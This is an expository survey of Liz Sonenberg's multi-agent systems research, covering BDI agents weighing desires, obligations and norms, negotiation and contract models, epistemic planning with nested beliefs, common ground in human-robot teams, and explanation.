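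The agent now owes money to three sellers for a book its owner needs only once. The budget is $50, and the two cheapest copies together would cost $63. Cancelling the Amazon order carries a $10 fee, although Amazon may waive it for a regular customer. Failing to pay on eBay carries no fee but damages the owner's public reputation. Backing out of the El Cheapo purchase causes some hassle, and only El Cheapo will think worse of the owner.

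| Seller paid | Price | Amazon fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Cheapo | $28 | $10 | $38 |
| Amazon | $40 | none | $40 |
| eBay | $35 | $10 | $45 |

All three choices fit the budget, but each ranking has a different one at the top. The desire to spend as little as possible favours El Cheapo. The authors judge that the penalties favour Amazon, the only seller that charges a fee. The norms require the agent to keep its commitments where it can and to put public ones first, which favours eBay.

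### Why no rule combines the rankings perfectly

It would be convenient to have one sensible method for combining any three rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is impossible when there are at least three options. Arrow was concerned with voters, but Dignum and colleagues cite a 1991 paper by Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman that extends the result to rankings within a single agent. Applied to the book, the theorem concerns five properties:

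- The combined ranking depends only on the separate rankings.
- If one source ranks Amazon above eBay and no other source disagrees, the combined ranking does the same.
- The order of Amazon and eBay depends only on how the sources order those two, and not on where they put El Cheapo.
- No single source always gets its way.
- If any source can compare two sellers, the combined ranking can compare them too.

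Each property is reasonable, but no method has all five for every possible set of rankings. An obvious candidate is to compare the sellers in pairs and let two sources outvote the third. The paper gives only the first choice of each source, so the following full rankings are partly assumed, as an illustration:

| Source | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desires | El Cheapo | Amazon | eBay |
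| Obligations | Amazon | eBay | El Cheapo |
| Norms | eBay | El Cheapo | Amazon |

El Cheapo ranks above Amazon on desires and norms, Amazon ranks above eBay on desires and obligations, and eBay ranks above El Cheapo on obligations and norms. An agent that followed the majority could therefore switch from Amazon to El Cheapo, then to eBay, then back to Amazon. Giving points for first, second and third place does not solve the problem, because every seller gets the same total.

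The authors consider several ways to resolve the conflict. One is to always give the same source priority. A "dutiful" agent puts obligations first and pays Amazon, a "social" agent follows norms and pays eBay, and a "hedonistic" agent follows desires and pays El Cheapo. This is simple, but the agent ignores how much is at stake in each case. Another is to convert all three rankings into numbers on one scale, so that a strong desire can outweigh a small penalty. The authors object that the weights would be fixed, whereas $10 matters less to a person as their income rises, and an obligation matters more when it is owed to someone they know and trust.

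They then suggest a rule of thumb for choosing between two options, which is to take the one favoured by at least two of the three sources. They defend it for each possible pair:

- Desires and obligations outweigh norms, because the agent chose to take on the obligations and so apparently values them more.
- Desires and norms outweigh obligations, because breaking the obligation mainly affects one other agent.
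- Obligations and norms outweigh desires, because others may punish an agent that ignores both, and it may need their help later.

With three options, the rule still works if two sources have the same first choice. In the book case every source has a different first choice, so the rule fails, but the paper is inconsistent about this. It says that the argument for desires and norms would lead the agent to pay eBay, although it has already said that the agent's desires favour El Cheapo. Shortly afterwards, it correctly says that the rule does not work when every source has a different favourite, "as was the case in our example".

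Finally, they suggest that the agent work out the consequences of each choice and compare the resulting situations. Paying El Cheapo, for instance, leads to a fine from Amazon, a bad reputation on eBay and the lowest price. This method takes more account of circumstances than a fixed order does. But they want the agent to compare the situations by their "scores", and they do not explain how it could add a fine to a bad reputation without the common scale they had just criticised.

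Amazon agrees to waive the fee, and the agent offers to pay eBay. The two-out-of-three rule would now lead to the same choice, because dropping Amazon no longer carries a penalty and the damage to the owner's reputation puts eBay first on obligations as well as norms. The agent then discovers that the eBay seller misdescribed the book, which allows it to cancel the bid. It orders through El Cheapo and satisfies all its desires, obligations and norms. Because the conflict has disappeared, the example never shows how a B-DOING agent would resolve it. The authors acknowledged that much remained to be done and saw their contribution as the analysis of the concepts, not the details of the logic.

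### A later design with numbers

Later researchers built working agents that take account of norms. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, describe one such design, called ν-BDI (pronounced "new BDI"). They use "norm" more broadly than Sonenberg and her co-authors, to cover both obligations and prohibitions. Their agent simulates each available plan before choosing one and gives it a score:

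score = value of the goal + credit for norms fulfilled − cost of norms violated

In their example, area 1 is flooding, and the agent plans to close it, evacuate its residents to another area and send in an emergency crew from a third. Closing area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, and a norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area. Another norm requires the crew to come from areas 2 to 4. The agent can carry out the plan in six ways, each of which gains a point for every norm it fulfills and loses a point for every norm it violates. Evacuating people to area 3 and sending the crew from area 4 scores 2, because it satisfies both norms. Evacuating them to area 2 and sending the crew from area 5 scores −2, and the other four options score 0.

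Like the extra step in the 2000 loop, the simulation reveals duties that the agent's own choice would create. For example, the prohibition on area 2 takes effect only because the agent closes area 1. But norms in ν-BDI depend on the agent's beliefs about the world, so ν-BDI could not represent Al's duty to warn Chris unless a designer also recorded Al's intentions as beliefs.

ν-BDI avoids the problem of combining rankings by using a common scale, as Dignum and colleagues had been reluctant to do. In the simple version that Meneguzzi and colleagues present, every fulfilled norm earns the same credit and every violation has the same cost. If Al's two tasks were equally valuable in themselves, helping Bob and telling Chris would score the same as helping Chris and telling Bob. A designer would have to add different weights to express the priority of the boss.

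### Breaking contracts and revealing goals

Sonenberg also studied obligations that an agent can buy its way out of. Sandholm and Lesser (1996), in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*, had proposed contracts that either party can leave by paying the other a penalty agreed in advance. Teague and Sonenberg (2002), in *Investigating Commitment Flexibility in Multi-Agent Contracts*, combined such contracts with reputation, so that an agent considers both how reliable it appears to others and how they have behaved in the past. For example, an agent has agreed to do a job for a profit of $20 and then receives an offer that would earn it $50, with a penalty of $10 for leaving the first contract. Switching gains it $20, but if a reputation for breaking contracts would cost it $25 in later business, it should keep the first contract.

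Agents with conflicting aims can also ask what the other side wants. Sonenberg worked on this "interest-based negotiation" with Rahwan, Dignum, Philippe Pasquier and others. *An empirical study of interest-based negotiation* (Pasquier, Hollands and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a customer who wants to hire a car for four days but cannot afford the price. Bargaining over the car alone would fail, but the seller asks what the car is for, learns that the customer has to get to a conference in Sydney, and offers a plane ticket for $250.

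Three years earlier, Rahwan, Pasquier and colleagues, in *On the benefits of exploiting underlying goals in argument-based negotiation*, had set out a formal framework for analysing which deals this approach makes possible. Pasquier and colleagues tested it in simulations where agents misjudged the value of each other's resources. When buyer and seller both underestimated that value, the buyer reached its goal in 13.4 per cent of cases where ordinary bargaining had failed. When the buyer overestimated it, revealing goals made no difference, because the seller accepted the first offer.

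In more complex settings, where both agents had goals of their own, ordinary bargaining occasionally did better. A helpful suggestion could change the order in which the agents tried their plans and make them miss a combination that would have worked. The researchers also could not prove that honesty was always an agent's best strategy. An agent might gain by inventing a goal or hiding a real one.

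## From teams of agents to agents that work with people

When a human porter replaces one of the hospital's robots, teamwork becomes harder because the porter has no plan library for a designer to inspect and doesn't broadcast a message after every step. He may also be wrong about what the robots are doing. To work with him, a robot has to estimate what he believes, including what he believes about the robot.

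Sonenberg worked on this problem in the 2010s with Tim Miller, Adrian Pearce, Christian Muise, Paolo Felli and, again, Frank Dignum. In a short paper on human-robot interaction, *Social planning for social HRI* (2016), they defended logic as a tool for social reasoning, as Dignum and Sonenberg had done in 2004. They also wrote that their approach was "informed by our experience with the BDI model of agency", but they did not trace any of it to the Melbourne work on mutual belief, joint plans or norms. Where those ideas seem to return, the link is inferred from the papers.

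One part of the BDI model, the ready-made plan library, did not carry over because Sonenberg and colleagues wanted agents that generate plans while running. *Towards Empathetic Planning* (2019) also does without the library. It uses planners that handle beliefs, since these planners can construct new plans.

Sonenberg later wrote the article *Logics and collaboration* (2023) alone. It appeared in a journal issue that, according to the bibliography dblp, honoured the logician John Newsome Crossley.

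### Planning with beliefs about beliefs

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Classical planners, the most developed kind, describe the world as a list of facts, each true or false. They have no special way to represent a nested belief, which is a belief about another agent's belief. In *Planning Over Multi-Agent Epistemic States* (2015), Muise, Belle, Sonenberg and four colleagues found a way to use classical planners for nested beliefs.

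In their opening example, Larry and Moe are going to assemble something together. Larry starts early, without Moe's knowledge. Larry believes that Moe believes the job has not begun, so Larry's plan has to include telling Moe when he arrives. A program can find this plan as follows:

1. List the belief statements. The designer sets a limit on how deeply beliefs may be nested, and the program lists every permitted statement up to that depth, such as "Moe believes the job has started". Each statement becomes one fact for the planner.
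2. Rewrite the actions. "Tell Moe" now makes "Moe believes the job has started" true.
3. Add the logical consequences. The same action must also make "Moe believes the job has not started" false, since otherwise Moe would hold contradictory beliefs.
4. Add what others notice. The designer specifies when an agent is aware of an action, for example only when it is in the same room. If Moe had been there when Larry started, starting the job would have changed Moe's beliefs too.
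5. Run a classical planner on the result.

The planner does not need to understand belief. It finds that "Moe believes the job has started" is false, that the goal requires it to be true, and that telling Moe will make it true.

All the statements describe the world as Larry sees it. If Larry is wrong about what Moe believes, the plan may include a pointless message or leave out a necessary one.

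The method also covers cases where an agent is unsure. Suppose Moe will believe Larry only if he thinks Larry is trustworthy, and Moe has no opinion about that. Moe then does not come to believe that the job has started, but he stops believing that it has not, because Larry might be right.

Under the joint intentions theory, Larry would have to tell Moe because of their commitment to each other. In this method, Larry tells Moe only if the goal depends on it. That avoids needless messages, but a designer who wants Larry to routinely keep Moe informed has to write this into the goal or the actions. Muise and colleagues said they would like to add teamwork protocols.

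### Reasoning as someone else

The same list of statements lets Larry reason as if he were Moe. The program keeps the statements that begin "Moe believes", removes those two words, and treats what remains as the state of the world. It also keeps only the action effects that Larry thinks Moe would take into account. Running the planner again gives the plan Larry would expect Moe to make, which here is to start the job from the beginning.

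Larry can repeat the procedure to work out what Moe would expect Larry to do. A designer can then ask, for example, whether Sue believes that Bob believes a plan exists.

The procedure assumes that the other agent has the same goal. This is reasonable for two robots assigned to one job, but a human colleague may also want to finish early or avoid the stairs. Larry could then be right about all of Moe's beliefs and still predict the wrong action.

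### How quickly the statements multiply

With no nesting, each fact gives two statements, one saying that it is true and one saying that it is false. Each further level multiplies the number by twice the number of agents, because each agent either believes or does not believe each statement from the level below. The number of statements at a given depth is therefore:

2 × facts × (2 × agents)^depth

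For two agents, Ann and Bob, and five facts, this gives:

| Depth | Example | Statements at this depth | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The door is locked | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | Bob believes the door is locked | 40 | 50 |
| 2 | Ann believes that Bob believes the door is locked | 160 | 210 |

The running total is the relevant figure because the planner uses statements of every depth up to the limit. With three agents, five facts and a depth of three, the total is 2,590. Muise and colleagues report the same number for a test called Corridor, in which three agents walk between rooms and make announcements that can also be heard in adjacent rooms. The program took 38.8 seconds on this test. The planner used only 0.01 seconds of that, and almost all the rest went to reading and translating the problem.

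Muise, Belle and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning*, reduced the number of statements by letting the designer mark some facts, such as the layout of a building, as always known. Everyone knows whether such a fact is true, and everyone knows that everyone knows, so the planner does not need nested beliefs about it. With three agents and a depth of three, a revised version of Corridor in which agents could also lie now needed 558 statements, and the whole run took 0.82 seconds.

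This only postpones the problem. With five agents and a depth of five, the translation took almost half an hour and produced 222,262 statements, and the planner then ran out of memory. The researchers replied that most of the interesting uses they had found needed a depth of only one or two.

Because they chose a standard planner, their method improves when other people build better planners. They tested this on Grapevine, a problem in which agents move between rooms and share secrets with whoever is present. On one version with four agents, their original planner took 216 seconds to find a plan, while a newer one took about two seconds but produced a longer plan, with 27 steps instead of 22.

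They also compared their program with EFP2.0, a planner that allows a wider range of beliefs. On a Grapevine problem with four agents and a four-part goal, their program took half a second and EFP2.0 took 45 minutes. Some of that difference came from facts irrelevant to the goal. When the researchers removed these by hand, EFP2.0 took 100 seconds, and on another problem it finished in 0.9 seconds while their program took 9.3.

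Tim Miller, a co-author of both papers, also worked on an alternative. In *What you get is what you see* (2019), Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky argued that methods which translate beliefs into classical planning become infeasible as problems grow. They separated reasoning about beliefs from the search for a plan, so the planner does not need a complete list of belief statements at the start.

### What the restrictions give up

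The 2015 method keeps the list finite by limiting how deeply beliefs can be nested and by excluding "either/or" beliefs. An agent can believe that the patient is in ward A, or have no belief about it, but it cannot believe that the patient is in ward A or ward B unless it believes one of these specifically.

This matters when a robot works with people. A robot may not know whether a patient has eaten, but it may know that the nurse knows. That means the nurse either believes that the patient has eaten or believes that the patient has not. Unless the robot can represent this, it has no reason to ask the nurse rather than the porter. Miller, Felli, Muise, Pearce and Sonenberg wrote a 2016 paper on "knowing whether" for this kind of restricted belief.

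Muise and colleagues defend the restriction by pointing out that classical planners typically do not support either/or statements even about plain facts. They argue that any efficient planner has to give up some expressiveness. A designer can still encode particular either/or conditions by hand, but must then make sure the logic remains correct.

The depth limit rules out mutual belief, which requires endlessly nested beliefs about each other's beliefs. Marking facts as always known restores it for things like a floor plan, but not for something two partners have just agreed on. Later researchers returned to the problem in *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (2024), which presents a method of planning with beliefs that a whole group holds in common.

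Two further assumptions fit robots better than people. The first is that the planning agent controls what all the other agents do, so a plan can include a step for the porter as if he were certain to carry it out. The second concerns actions with several possible outcomes, such as asking someone a yes/no question. The 2021 version allows these, and the robot prepares for each answer, but it assumes that if the robot repeats an action often enough in the same situation, every outcome will eventually occur. This is wrong for questions, as the researchers concede, because a nurse who says that the patient has not eaten will give the same answer when asked again.

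### Common ground

People who do something together rely on common ground, the information they share and can take for granted. Sonenberg and colleagues took the idea from the psychologist Herbert Clark's model of conversation. It closely resembles the mutual belief that robot teams need for a joint plan, but this resemblance is inferred, and they do not say that they drew on mutual belief.

In their example, a self-driving car and a pedestrian arrive at a crossing together. The safe plan for each is to let the other go first, so neither moves. Two people would resolve this with eye contact and a nod. Because they can see that the signal has arrived, they form a mutual belief about who will go first. Robots cannot establish mutual belief by acknowledging radio messages that may get lost.

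A car would need good sensors to recognise the nod and some model of the pedestrian to interpret it. A young child's nod, for instance, is weaker evidence because the child may not be able to judge what the driver believes, so the driver should be more cautious.

In "Logics of Common Ground" (2017), Miller, Jens Pfau, Sonenberg and Yoshihisa Kashima tried to define common ground formally. Part of the difficulty is that partners can rely on something they do not all know, or even believe. A nurse may accept a robot's estimate that the lift will be free at ten, and arrange the morning around it, while privately doubting it. A definition based on knowledge or belief would exclude the estimate from their common ground, but one based on acceptance would include it.

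The paper also warns that giving agents more autonomy can add to people's workload. If a robot learns that the X-ray room has moved and suddenly leaves the ward without being told to, the nurse may have to stop and work out why. That may take longer than giving the robot an instruction would have.

This again raises the question of how much team-mates should tell each other. Sonenberg published two related papers in 2016. One, with Abhizna Butchibabu, Christopher Sparano-Huiban and Julie Shah, was about implicit coordination in human teams, where people anticipate what their team-mates need without waiting to be asked. The other, with Ronal Singh and Miller, was about communication and shared mental models in teams whose members depend on each other's work. Team-mates share a mental model when they have a similar understanding of the task and each other's parts in it.

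Sometimes an agent knows too little about a person to work out what that person believes. People in this position often rely on stereotypes about the person's group or role, and Sonenberg and colleagues wanted agents to be able to do the same. In one of their scenarios, a lord sends a peasant to find the White Knight, who is known to be brave and trustworthy, and to hunt a monster called the Wumpus with him. One hunter can kill the Wumpus if it is asleep, but it takes two if it is awake. The peasant has never seen a knight and mistakes the Black Knight for the White Knight.

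The peasant now trusts the Black Knight because of a stereotype that belongs to someone else. The Black Knight realises this, so he has a correct nested belief about the peasant's false belief. They agree that the knight will whistle to signal whether the Wumpus is awake. The knight could use what he knows about the peasant's fears honestly, to plan a hunt that the peasant will go along with, or he could deceive the peasant by giving the wrong signal, which the peasant would probably believe.

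### Explanation and deception

Much of Sonenberg's recent work is about explaining the output of AI systems to their users. The University of Melbourne lists 2023 papers on how explanations affect automation bias, which is people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice, and on explaining a model's confidence by describing what would have changed it. A 2024 chapter proposes decision support that starts from hypotheses and evidence, and two 2025 articles deal with explanations for tactical decisions and with whether people can act on the advice an explanation gives them. Sonenberg has also studied deception, including in two papers on stage magic. A 2016 paper with Wally Smith and Dignum gives a logical analysis of conjuring tricks, and a 2021 paper examines how an environment can help a deceiver. The connection with nested beliefs is again inferred, but it is close, because someone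 explaining a decision has to judge what the listener already believes, and a conjuror has to judge what the audience will conclude from what it sees.

### BDI ideas in recent work

Other researchers have continued to use BDI programs for agents that deal with people. *Incorporating social practices in BDI agent systems* (2019) describes a simulated care robot that tracks which social practice (the standard way of behaving in a familiar situation) applies. The robot uses the practice to choose among its existing plans. The designers wanted something between fully scripted interaction, which tends to break down when circumstances change, and completely open interaction, which does not scale. In the simulation, following the practice helped the robot interact more successfully with its patient over a longer period. Dignum, Sonenberg and their co-authors treated norms similarly in 2000, as reasons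 for choosing a plan and not as part of the plan itself.

Interest has also revived because of "agentic systems", which usually means language models that carry out tasks with tools. In 2025 Michael Winikoff, a longtime researcher on multi-agent systems, gave a talk to industry on what builders of agentic systems could learn from 30 years of engineering multi-agent ones. One possible lesson concerns nested beliefs. A language model can write a sensible message to a porter, but a designer can't tell from the message alone which assumptions about the porter's knowledge went into it. In a planner like the one Muise, Sonenberg and their co-authors built, the designer can look up those assumptions and correct them.

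Sonenberg discussed the field's direction in a 2024 conference keynote, *Agents and Humans*. Its abstract mentions challenges for human-centred AI but not language models. Three of its eight references concern the "ironies" of automation or AI, a phrase that dates from a 1983 article by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Bainbridge argued that automating the easy parts of a job can leave people with the hardest parts and less practice at doing them.
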